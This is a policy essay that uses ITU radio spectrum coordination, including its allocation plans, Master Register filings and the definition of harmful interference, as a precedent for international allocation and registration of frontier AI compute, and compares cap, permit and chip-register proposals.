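# ITU radio spectrum coordination as a precedent for allocating frontier AI compute between countries

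## What the ITU does, and what a compute allocation would be

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency through which 194 states agree on how to use the radio spectrum. Under its treaties, states divide the spectrum among types of use, register the frequencies on which their stations transmit, and complain to one another when a foreign signal interferes with a station that follows the rules. In recent years, AI policy researchers have discussed international limits on compute, the computing power companies use to train the most advanced AI systems. If states agreed to divide compute among themselves, they would need a unit of measurement, a register of who holds what, a way to check the entries, and somewhere to take complaints. The ITU has run such a system for radio for about a century.

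### Why radio has a treaty

Two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) quotes a US Navy report on wireless telegraphy from December 1899. The report describes how, if a third station within range starts to signal while two others are exchanging messages, the signals at the receiving station become "confused and unintelligible". National law cannot solve this problem, because the interfering transmitter may be in another country and radio waves travel "with no regard for political frontiers" (ITU, *Questions of a general nature*). ITU also bases the case for international rules on fairness, because the spectrum is a limited natural resource and all countries should have equitable access to it.

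Germany called the first radio conference, in Berlin in 1903, largely to break the Marconi company's dominance rather than to prevent interference. Marconi's contracts forbade its operators to communicate with rival equipment even in an emergency. When interference came up, the British delegate said nobody knew whether science had advanced far enough to prevent it. Two days later Germany proposed only a general principle, that states should organise their stations "as far as possible" so as not to interfere with others. A second Berlin conference in 1906 produced the first treaty regulations, and a conference in Washington in 1927 added the first international table of frequencies and a system for notifying their use. Those rules grew into the Radio Regulations, the binding treaty on radio frequencies and satellite orbits. According to ITU, the 2024 edition fills four volumes and more than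 2,000 pages and covers over 40 kinds of radio service.

### Allocation and assignment

The Radio Regulations distinguish between a frequency allocation, which opens a band to a type of service such as broadcasting or maritime radio, and a frequency assignment, which authorises one station to use a frequency. The international table of allocations divides the spectrum into bands, with some differences between three regions of the world, and ranks the services within a band as primary or secondary. A secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary one and cannot claim protection from it. Some bands carry other conditions. Between 2,400 and 2,500 MHz, for example, radio services must accept interference from industrial, scientific and medical equipment, including microwave ovens. National authorities start from this table when they choose frequencies for the stations they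 license.

An ITU allocation does not give spectrum to any particular country. A compute allocation, as the term is used here, is a share of compute that an international arrangement would recognise a state or company as entitled to use. That is closer to a radio assignment, or to the special plans that reserve frequencies in certain bands for individual countries. An argument from ITU "allocations" to national compute quotas therefore relies on two different uses of the same word.

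### Who can do what

Administrations, the government bodies that act for states in ITU procedures, do most of the work. They license stations, negotiate with their neighbours and notify assignments to the ITU. As Jakhu sets out in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, Article 6 of the ITU Constitution obliges states to follow the rules only for stations that provide international services or could cause harmful interference to another country's radio. It exempts services covered by Article 48, which deals with military radio. Governments are therefore largely free to decide how to regulate purely domestic stations that don't cause interference abroad.

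The Radiocommunication Bureau (the Bureau) is the permanent staff in Geneva. It applies the Radio Regulations to administrations' submissions and keeps the Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register), in which assignments gain international recognition. According to ITU, it also investigates cases of harmful interference and helps to resolve them. It cannot license a station or switch one off. Jakhu writes that the Bureau does not step into disputes automatically and has little authority when it does.

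The member states elect the twelve part-time members of the Radio Regulations Board (the Board), which sits above the Bureau. The Board interprets the treaty but cannot amend it. According to ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, its members normally meet up to four times a year. They approve the rules of procedure that the Bureau follows, and consider matters that those rules do not settle and interference cases that the Bureau has failed to resolve.

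Only a world radiocommunication conference can do that. States hold one about every four years and will hold the next at the end of 2027. The process is deliberately slow. States fix the general scope of an agenda four to six years ahead, and the ITU Council, made up of 48 member states, sets the final version two years before the conference. A separate Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, also meets every four years to elect the leadership and decide what the organisation should work on. Each state has one vote, though delegates mostly decide by consensus, and more than 900 companies and other organisations take part without a vote (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026, *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*). This arrangement would be awkward for compute, because a few companies own much of the resource and most of the voting states would hold hardly any.

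### Harmful interference

The whole system depends on the definition of harmful interference, which sets no numerical threshold. Interference is harmful if it endangers radionavigation or another safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service that follows the Radio Regulations.

For the first four decades, radio treaties did not define interference. The regulations that states agreed in Cairo in 1938 used the word more than 75 times without defining it. By the end of the Second World War, the official list of frequencies had become useless because it included many stations that no longer existed and omitted many that had gone on the air unregistered. Delegates rebuilt the system at Atlantic City in 1947. They created a board to examine and record frequency assignments, the forerunner of today's Bureau and Board, and needed to define the interference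 it was supposed to prevent.

Five countries proposed wordings for the definition. France gave the fullest reasons, arguing that a definition would provide a legal basis for recourse and discourage excessive complaints. Because safety services cannot tolerate delay, the French draft counted any hindrance to them as jamming, while for other services it required repeated hindrance before a complaint could be made. On the evening of 25 July, five delegates took part in a one-hour sub-subcommittee meeting that adopted a text. The American delegate was the only one to object, and he objected only to part of it. He feared that the word "induction" would oblige governments to shield household appliances and the spark plugs of cars.

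Later conferences had several chances to add figures to the definition. In 1959 India proposed counting degradation of a service as harm, with a footnote tying it to message speed, error rate and the signal-to-interference ratio. The conference accepted degradation but added "seriously" before it and dropped the footnote. Tenhula and Frank found no record of a discussion. In April 1971, ahead of a conference on space radio, the board at the time reported that it had threshold ratios for predicting interference, but no data on how far or for how long interference had to exceed them to cause serious degradation. That summer the delegates complained in a recommendation that the qualitative definition led to a "purely subjective estimation of the nuisance", but they left the definition unchanged.

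In the 1979 settlement, delegates defined "permissible interference", which meets numerical criteria, and "accepted interference", a higher level that two or more administrations agree to tolerate. Administrations use both terms in coordination, when they work out, before a station starts operating, whether it will disturb others. Delegates left the definition of harmful interference, the term that matters once someone complains, almost unchanged. Iraq's delegate asked whether the words "seriously" and "repeatedly" in it made the threshold too high. Britain strongly opposed any change, and the French delegate read the definition as meaning catastrophic interference.

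Nobody at these meetings seems to have written down a full case for leaving numbers out of the definition. The most likely reason, implicit in the French draft of 1947, is that no single threshold suits every service. A crackle that spoils a concert may leave a Morse message readable, and a brief gap that barely matters in a telephone call may be dangerous to a pilot. The lack of a threshold leaves room for argument, and an advisory council to the US communications regulator concluded in 2014 that deciding whether interference is harmful is "technically complex and highly subjective". Critics tend to overlook the legal test in the last part of the definition, under which a station that breaks the rules cannot be a victim of harmful interference, however bad its reception.

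### Compute, and why proposals fix on it

An AI chip is a processor that performs many additions and multiplications at once. Each addition or multiplication is called an operation. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick, can perform about a million billion (10^15) operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply electricity and cooling and connect the chips so that they work as one machine. In a training run, the chips adjust the numbers inside a model over weeks or months until it performs well on its training data.

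The size of a run is the total number of operations, which follows from four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million). A quarter as many chips would reach the same total in roughly a year. A chip count therefore measures capacity rather than the computing someone has done, which is measured in operations.

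People who want to govern AI are drawn to compute because it is easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are all information that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips are physical objects that have a location and need power. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 70 megawatts at full load, before any cooling. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, which reduces this concentration but does not end it.

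*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists control of inputs, including compute, as one function an international body might perform. It says this could make monitoring more feasible, but warns of significant drawbacks because the technology has so many ordinary uses. The chips that train a dangerous model can also be used to answer customers' questions or help design a drug, and an inspector can't tell which by counting them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further and propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training.

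"Frontier" AI has no fixed threshold. The term means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model drops out of the class as newer ones pass it. In late 2026 a handful of companies, most of them American, train such models, with Chinese developers some months behind. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, then over the four years between two radio conferences, the compute needed to train a model of the same ability would fall to one hundredth. Radio coordination has not had to deal with a comparable change, because the spectrum gets more crowded but the size of a megahertz is fixed.

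### Where things stand

No international body allocates compute. In a 2023 survey of existing institutions, the only control on AI inputs that Ho and colleagues listed was the export rules that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China. These rules decide who may buy, but they don't entitle anyone to a share, and buyers have no agreed register to appeal to.

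The ITU works on AI, but not on allocating compute. The Secretary-General's 2026 report to the Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, groups the work under solutions, skills and standards. The Plenipotentiary Conference that ended in Doha on 27 November 2026 kept the same focus. Delegates from 179 states agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills, according to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. The listed priorities do not include chips, data centres or computing power. The full texts might contain more, but the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Delegates did extend the ITU's reach within radio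 by passing the conference's first resolution on lunar exploration, which concerns spectrum and orbits around the Moon.

The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, would also resist a larger ITU role in AI. Before the conference it proposed amending the ITU's resolution on AI to prohibit work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a veteran writer on the ITU, criticised the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, but it is unclear from the published priorities what became of it. Nine months earlier the United States had objected strongly when the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel to advance understanding of AI (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Given these objections, it is unlikely to welcome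 an international register of its companies' chips, at least for now.

Ferguson and Haqq-Misra have used the ITU as a model for relations between future settlements on Mars. Nobody appears to have published a comparably detailed design for compute, which is harder to coordinate in one respect. A radio operator who ignores the register eventually interferes with someone's reception, which gives them reason to complain, but a data centre can train a model in secret without disrupting anyone's equipment. Could states still allocate, register and check compute as they do radio frequencies?

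## Deciding what to share out, and in what unit

States can't register shares of compute until they agree on what they are dividing and how much each may have. The ITU shares out satellite frequencies in two ways. In most bands, states that file earlier get priority. In a few, a plan reserves some capacity for every state in advance.

Both methods are meant to serve Article 44 of the ITU Constitution, reprinted in ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-12* (2011). States must "bear in mind" that frequencies and orbits are limited natural resources, and use them rationally, efficiently and economically so that countries "may have equitable access" to them. They must also take into account the special needs of developing countries and the geography of particular countries. The article doesn't define "equitable" or set any shares, and states have shown little interest in doing so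 since. A 1997 conference asked the Board to work on connecting the principle to the filing procedures. The Board reported to the 2000 and 2003 conferences, which noted its reports and took no action. After 2007 the Bureau twice invited administrations to contribute ideas, but by mid-2011 none had.

### First come, first served, and plans

Where the ITU applies first come, first served, a state publishes the details of its planned satellite system and negotiates with states whose earlier systems it might disturb, fitting its own around theirs. ITU defends this as efficient because states fill gaps in the orbit as needs arise, and no capacity sits idle for countries that can't use it yet. That argument holds only if states file for genuine needs, but some file speculatively for satellites they may never launch. In *Introduction to BSS & FSS Plans*, an ITU seminar presentation, Wang (2022)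 acknowledged that latecomers may find that early users have taken everything.

Under a plan, each country has a fixed orbital position and can use a set amount of spectrum there whenever it is ready. Matas and Henri, in *ITU Radio Regulatory Framework for Small Satellite Design and Operation*, describe plans as a way to protect the rights of countries that cannot yet use these resources. States adopted one such plan, Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, in 1988. It covers satellites in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and sets aside 800 MHz in each direction for links between fixed ground stations (ITU lists the bands). Each state's reserved place is called an allotment. Two to eight years before a satellite's planned start of service, a state asks the Bureau to convert its allotment into an assignment (ITU, 2016).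 If the Bureau later cancels the assignment, it restores the allotment to the plan, so the country keeps its place even if its project fails.

A reserved entry can still lose value because states may file additional systems in the same bands. As these accumulate, an unused entry can suffer more interference than the planners intended, as happened in the plans for satellite broadcasting. ITU reports that 41 administrations obtained new assignments at the 2023 conference to replace degraded ones. Delegates also decided that anyone whose system would degrade an entry beyond the permitted tolerance needs the explicit agreement of the affected state.

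Under first come, first served, poorer states get access only if they can afford a satellite before the good positions fill up. A plan gives them a place, but not the money to use it. They still push for plans, or something like them, when a new band becomes valuable. The African Telecommunications Union has asked the 2027 radio conference to consider equitable access to frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. The union fears that first come, first served will limit developing countries' future access, according to the Uganda Communications Commission's *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026).

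### What equal shares of compute would mean

A compute version of Appendix 30B would reserve a share for every country. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An equal split among the ITU's 194 member states would give each about 104,000. A split by population would give China roughly 3.5 million, three times the 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to it, and the United States about 840,000.

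According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, which would be some 15 million chips if that share is applied to Epoch AI's total. It is hard to imagine an American government giving up more than nine-tenths of them, and the main proposals for governing compute don't call for this.

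### One ceiling for everyone

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes one ceiling for everyone instead of dividing compute into national shares. The draft treaty would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations and require national regulation of systems above 10^21. It gives no country a right to chips, but promises those without data centres that members will work together to spread the benefits of safe AI. The parties would review the ceiling in Geneva at least once a year, and a future international agency would be responsible for adjusting it. A related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would begin with national caps in the United States and Britain.

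*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) calls a blanket cap on compute for AI development harsh, unrealistic and bad for research, and proposes instead to cap the operations companies spend each year on running models for consumers. The number in the draft treaty supports this objection. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That is twenty times the draft treaty's ceiling, so the treaty would have outlawed a model that was already on sale. Miotti and Wasil answer that the danger justifies the ban, and that the agency could lift it given compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level AI safely. Whether this is convincing depends almost entirely on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be.

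### Permits that companies can trade

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes letting companies buy larger shares. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and issue permits, some or all of them by auction. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on the size of its run and a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. For example, for a run of 10^26 operations, a careless company with a multiplier of 2 would need four times as many permits as a careful one with a multiplier of 0.5. Poorer countries would receive auction money rather than compute, to help pay for their auditors and AI infrastructure.

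Christoph admits that developers might split up their training to stay below the thresholds, that monitoring could turn into government surveillance, and that regulators handed out too many permits in the early years of Europe's carbon market. He replies that bank regulators manage similar problems, and that the emissions covered by the European scheme have fallen by about 47 per cent. But the European Union already had institutions that could set and enforce a cap, and Christoph doesn't say who would do this for the United States and China.

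AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which countries agree on caps and then sell tradable permits to the highest bidders. In 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined speed of 5 billion Nvidia H100s. Each state would share out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out, this would spread only the proceeds and leave the capital with a few owners.

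National caps also need a starting point. According to a review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, there is no obvious starting point for robots, which the plan would also cap. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has. The United States leads in chips, so the two countries would probably swap positions on how to cap them.

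### Chips for countries that regulate

Belfield models his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" on nuclear controls. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. A new international AI agency would similarly help determine whether a country's regulation of frontier AI meets agreed standards. Only countries that pass could build up large numbers of advanced chips, and they could import as many as they could pay for. The agency would shape the standards, but real power would lie with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies control the supply chain.

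Belfield expects three complaints: that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world unfairly into haves and have-nots, and antagonise China. He answers that American export controls already create the same incentives, and in 2024 he judged the resulting smuggling to be fairly small. Those controls also give an excluded country no way to regain access, whereas his agreement would. This answers the complaint about China reasonably well but the one about fairness less well, because a poor country with exemplary regulation would still have to pay for the chips.

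*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the practical objection that this and other international proposals depend on tools that are not ready, such as reliable metering built into chips. Belfield's first step, a register of chips and their owners, is less demanding and could start with reports from six companies.

### Shared ownership

States could jointly own a project that uses the chips instead of dividing them up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks.) Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment,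 and free access to inventions and technical data.

Votes depended on usage. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. American negotiators had kept the founding talks out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state, as in the ITU. If votes depended on compute today, the United States would start with about 75 per cent.

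The most serious objection is that AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites did, so the United States might refuse to share it. Forethought suggests giving a few close allies full access and offering other countries a more limited membership. It also argues that the gains could be large enough to make even a small share worth having. But most ITU members would then get whatever the founders chose to offer. Forethought takes no position on whether countries should build AGI together.

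### Keeping compute among allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, want the United States and other democracies to build data centres in one another's territory and stay ahead of authoritarian states, instead of spreading compute around the world. A government that hosts data centres can tax them, inspect them and decide what they may be used for. They argue that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI for surveillance and repression, and would be more likely to hide accidents. A comfortable lead would also ease the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. The coalition would be a loose network with joint safety research, common rules for reporting incidents and quicker approval for members' investments.

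Allies have a lot to gain from this, since the European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute. They would also become more dependent on the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services can keep its formal sovereignty while losing practical control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a host doesn't automatically control a foreign company's data centre, but think hosting brings leverage. Even a single-digit share of world supply would give a country some leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch off that compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) favours more independence. It says mid-sized economies could probably train frontier models within a few years if they pooled their compute, though keeping up after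 that would take much more investment.

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that set national limits on chip exports to a middle tier of countries and required its largest cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that one aim was to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted partner countries. The government dropped the rule that May. Unlike an Appendix 30B allotment, which guarantees a country a share, these quotas only set a maximum.

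The case for an allied lead is weakest on how China would respond. Exclusion would give democracies the breathing space that Phillips-Robins and colleagues want if it slowed China down, but it would tighten the race if China built faster in response. They themselves describe an all-out Chinese effort to catch up.

### Chips, operations or megawatts

Suppose a country had a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the equal share worked out above, and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the same quota in other units would be:

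- speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- work done in a year of 31.6 million seconds: about 1.3 × 10^27 operations
- power: about 100 megawatts

The power figure uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb that a 10-megawatt facility holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure is higher than the 70 megawatts the chips alone would draw because the servers and cooling also use electricity.

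These quantities match only for one kind of chip. Nvidia's later GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the same numerical precision. By December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s on just over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each. If the country replaced its H100s with GB200s, a quota of 100,000 physical chips would allow two and a half times as much computing as before. A quota of 100 megawatts would allow about a quarter more. A quota in H100-equivalents would allow the same amount as before, which would take only 40,000 chips and 80 megawatts.

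Better algorithms erode every one of these quotas. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in two years, as the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite suggest, the combined effect after two years would be:

| Quota fixed as | Amount | Computing allowed after the switch to GB200s | What the quota can achieve with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 100,000 | 2.5 times as much | 25 times as much |
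| Megawatts | 100 | 1.25 times as much | 12.5 times as much |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | the same | 10 times as much |
| Operations per year | 1.3 × 10^27 | the same | 10 times as much |

At that rate, a model that needed the whole quota for 90 days would need it for only nine days two years later. To stop the quota from becoming more powerful, states would have to cut it by about two-thirds every year. Yearly meetings like those in Miotti and Wasil's treaty could in principle do this, but few governments would want to defend the cuts at home. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that regulators should use training-compute thresholds, if at all, as a first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

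The unit also needs a precise definition. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a quota in operations must specify their precision. Miotti and Wasil's treaty counts 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training at lower precision, so on a literal reading much of it would not count towards the ceiling.

A limit on the total operations in a training run also doesn't restrict how quickly a developer performs them, or how much compute it uses to run the finished model. *Keep the Future Human*, another proposal for hard limits, caps both total computation and its rate. A quota on chips covers training and everyday use, but doesn't distinguish between them.

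Megawatts are the least precise of these units. Belfield expects that a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents on 5 gigawatts. Twenty million actual H100s would need about 20 gigawatts, so he must be assuming hardware at least four times as efficient. H100-equivalents look like the best unit for national shares and operations the best for individual training runs, with electricity as a rough check on both.

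### A shortage that states would have to create

Spectrum is scarce for physical reasons, since engineers can fit more signals into a band but can't create more spectrum. But the scarcity is local, so a frequency that is busy in Kampala may be free in Lima. A satellite covers a much larger area than a ground transmitter, which is why countries compete for positions in orbit. A frequency doesn't wear out with use, and it becomes available again as soon as the transmitter stops.

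Companies can manufacture more chips, and one country's data centre doesn't stop another's from working. Today's shortages come from limited factories, electricity and money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. A compute quota would deliberately limit something the world could otherwise keep producing.

Spectrum reserved for a country can sit unused for decades without deteriorating, but Belfield notes that a new generation of chips can make existing ones outdated within years or even months. A compute plan could therefore reserve only a right to buy or build chips later. That right would be worth little to a country without the money to use it, unless the country could sell it.

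Article 44's argument that countries should have fair access to a resource because nature limits it therefore doesn't apply to compute. Supporters of quotas need a different reason. They can argue that very large amounts of compute are dangerous, or that it is unfair for a few countries to hold nearly all of it. These two arguments conflict, since the first supports having few holders and the second supports having many.

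## Filing, coordinating and recording a claim

Once states had agreed on a unit for compute and how to divide the compute between them, they would need to record who holds what. The ITU does this for satellites in bands that have no plan, under Articles 9 and 11 of the Radio Regulations. The two articles filled 23 pages in the 2015 edition, and later conferences have kept the main deadlines in them.

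### From a request to an entry

When a company wants to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, its administration has to file a coordination request with the Bureau, including the data listed in Appendix 4 of the Radio Regulations. These data describe the satellite as a source and receiver of radio signals. They include its orbital position, frequencies, transmitter power, antenna beams and service area, and the ground stations it will work with. Once the Bureau has a complete request, the administration has seven years to get the satellite into operation.

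The Bureau checks that the frequencies are open to this kind of service and calculates which other networks might cause or suffer interference. Article 9, ITU's *Procedure for effecting coordination with or obtaining agreement of other administrations*, gives the Bureau four months to publish the request and a list of those networks. Any administration that thinks it belongs on the list then has four months to ask to be added, and must give technical reasons.

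The administrations already on the list have the same four months to agree or object. An objector has to identify which of its own assignments are at risk and suggest a solution if it can. The two sides then negotiate, perhaps over lower power or a narrower beam. They can ask the Bureau to assess the interference, but the Bureau can't impose a settlement.

A listed administration that never replies loses its right to complain. If the requesting side asks for help, the Bureau demands an answer, waits 30 days, sends a reminder and waits another 15. After that, the silent administration counts as having promised to tolerate interference from the new network and not to interfere with it. In 2026 Iran asked for relief from this rule. According to ITU, the Bureau has counted Iran as an objector since 28 February whenever it identified the country as potentially affected. Iran later resumed sending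 its own objections, and the Board told the Bureau to end the arrangement if Iran no longer needed it.

After coordination, the administration notifies the Bureau of the assignments, no more than three years before the satellite starts operating. ITU's *The Notification and Recording of Frequency Assignments in the Space Services* (2016), a seminar paper, explains that a notice gets an official date of receipt only when it is complete. If the Bureau then asks for a clarification, the administration has 30 days to reply or the notice gets a later date. The Bureau examines notices in date order, so a later date puts the notice further back in the queue.

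The Bureau checks whether the notice complies with the table of allocations and technical limits, such as the maximum signal strength at the ground, and whether the administration has coordinated with everyone it should have. If coordination has failed with someone, the administration can ask the Bureau to work out how likely harmful interference is.

The Bureau's check on coordination depends largely on trust. It cannot compare every notice with the "voluminous correspondence" from the negotiations, so it accepts the notifying administration's own list of the countries that have agreed and compares that with the list the Bureau published earlier. A country wrongly named as having agreed would presumably protest when it saw the published notice.

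### What an entry is worth

An assignment in the Master Register has what ITU calls the right to international recognition if ITU finds that it conforms to the allocation table and technical limits. Other administrations must take the entry into account when they choose their own frequencies, to avoid harmful interference. Where coordination applies, the strength of the entry also depends on which administrations have agreed to it. The holder doesn't own the frequency, and later users can plan their own use around the recorded assignment.

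An assignment can be recorded despite an objection. If the Bureau finds that harmful interference is likely, it returns the notice, but the administration can resubmit it and insist. Under Article 11, ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*, the Bureau must then record the assignment and note whose assignments were the basis for its finding. If the new station does cause harmful interference to one of those assignments, its administration must eliminate the interference immediately, and the Board can cancel the entry if the two sides fail to resolve the matter. The Bureau removes the note if they later reach agreement. This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about predictions, because the new station can start operating and both sides can see whether it causes interference.

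Entries that do not follow the allocation table or other technical rules have the weakest status. The Bureau records them for information only, and the administration must first promise that the station will not cause harmful interference to stations that follow the rules or claim protection from them.

### Fourteen months instead of four

In early 2026 the Bureau was taking 14 months to process coordination requests, according to ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026). The seven-year limit keeps running during processing, so an applicant could lose a sixth of its time before the period for objections began.

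The backlog was partly the result of budget constraints, which had led to a recruitment freeze and left posts in the Bureau empty. The ITU charges for processing satellite filings, but under its accounting rules it can't count a fee as income until it publishes the filing, so the backlog also delayed money that could have helped to clear it. By the end of 2025 the ITU had received 4.2 million Swiss francs that it could not yet spend, and it had not sent invoices for more than 190 other requests, worth about 3.8 million francs.

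The filings had also grown. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record the Bureau's Director, Mario Maniewicz, telling the Board in March that one administration had filed for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025 and that another had promised even more. Nobody expected all of these satellites to be launched, but the Bureau still had to process the filings. Fees had once ended a similar flood of "paper" satellites, which existed only as filings for geostationary positions, but they don't deter today's operators, who are rich and compete fiercely. New charges for large filings took effect in January 2026, but in March the Board still concluded that the fee system did not discourage unrealistic ones. Software faults and extra work from the 2023 radio conference added to the delay.

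By March the ITU had resumed hiring, and the Bureau hoped to clear the backlog within 9 to 12 months of four new staff starting work. The ITU Council later agreed to strengthen the department over two years (ITU). But backlogs tend to recur. In 2017 the Bureau had just cut an earlier delay to about four months, and the Council had approved three extra posts to help it keep up (ITU). One Board member warned in March 2026 that a long backlog could lead administrations and operators to disregard the Radio Regulations.

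### Military satellites and Article 48

Some governments have used the freedom that Article 48 of the ITU Constitution gives military radio to avoid questions about satellites in the Master Register. A 2022 article on the website of Kratos, an American satellite technology company, reported that when the Bureau suspected a registered satellite had missed its deadline, the government could invoke Article 48 to avoid proving that the satellite existed. Governments also invoked it when other countries complained of interference, even where there was strong evidence that the broadcasts were commercial.

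That July, the Board took the position that states could not invoke Article 48 just to stop the Bureau from investigating, or for stations with any non-military use. If reliable information suggested that a state had misused the article, the Bureau and the Board could ask for clarification and apply the normal rules. The Board also noted that military assignments get international recognition and protection only if they are in the Master Register. This is the best argument for allowing questions, because although a defence ministry can keep a frequency secret, it is hard to justify claiming the benefits of registration while refusing to confirm that there is anything to protect.

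Article 48 of the ITU Constitution gives member states freedom over their military radio installations. In October 2022, the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted a resolution on possible abuses of that freedom, as reported in Agerpres' *ITU 2022 resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022). Delegates noted that the Radio Regulations had no specific procedure for invoking Article 48 when the Bureau processes and records military frequency assignments. The resolution, ITU's *Use of frequency assignments by military radio installations for national defence services* (2022), left the freedom in the Constitution.

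### A compute filing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that includes a register of chips. The treaty is modelled on arms control rather than radio, and it is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people, not to share out compute. But a system of national shares would need to record much the same things.

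The draft applies to any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed this threshold by accident.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and runs above 10^22 would need approval. For models that already exist, it would ban further training above 10^23. These figures explain the choice of 16 chips. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at half their peak speed would manage:

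16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

An undeclared cluster of that size would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The draft counts operations as their 16-bit equivalent or as the plain total, whichever is higher. Low-precision training would therefore count, though it might not under Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register the clusters in its jurisdiction, though the companies that own the chips could keep them. Similarly, under ITU rules, the country where a ground station stands is responsible for coordinating it. States would submit the register to a new technical body and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to notify the body of any movement of AI chips two weeks ahead and wait for its approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body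 certified their destruction.

The list of required data leaves out the owner and the electricity supply, and a system of national shares would need both. If an American company keeps chips in Malaysia, states have to decide whose share the chips count against, and they can't do that without knowing the owner. The electricity figure would help catch false declarations. If a site declared 10,000 H100-equivalents but drew 30 megawatts, about three times what Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb predicts, its operator would have to explain the difference.

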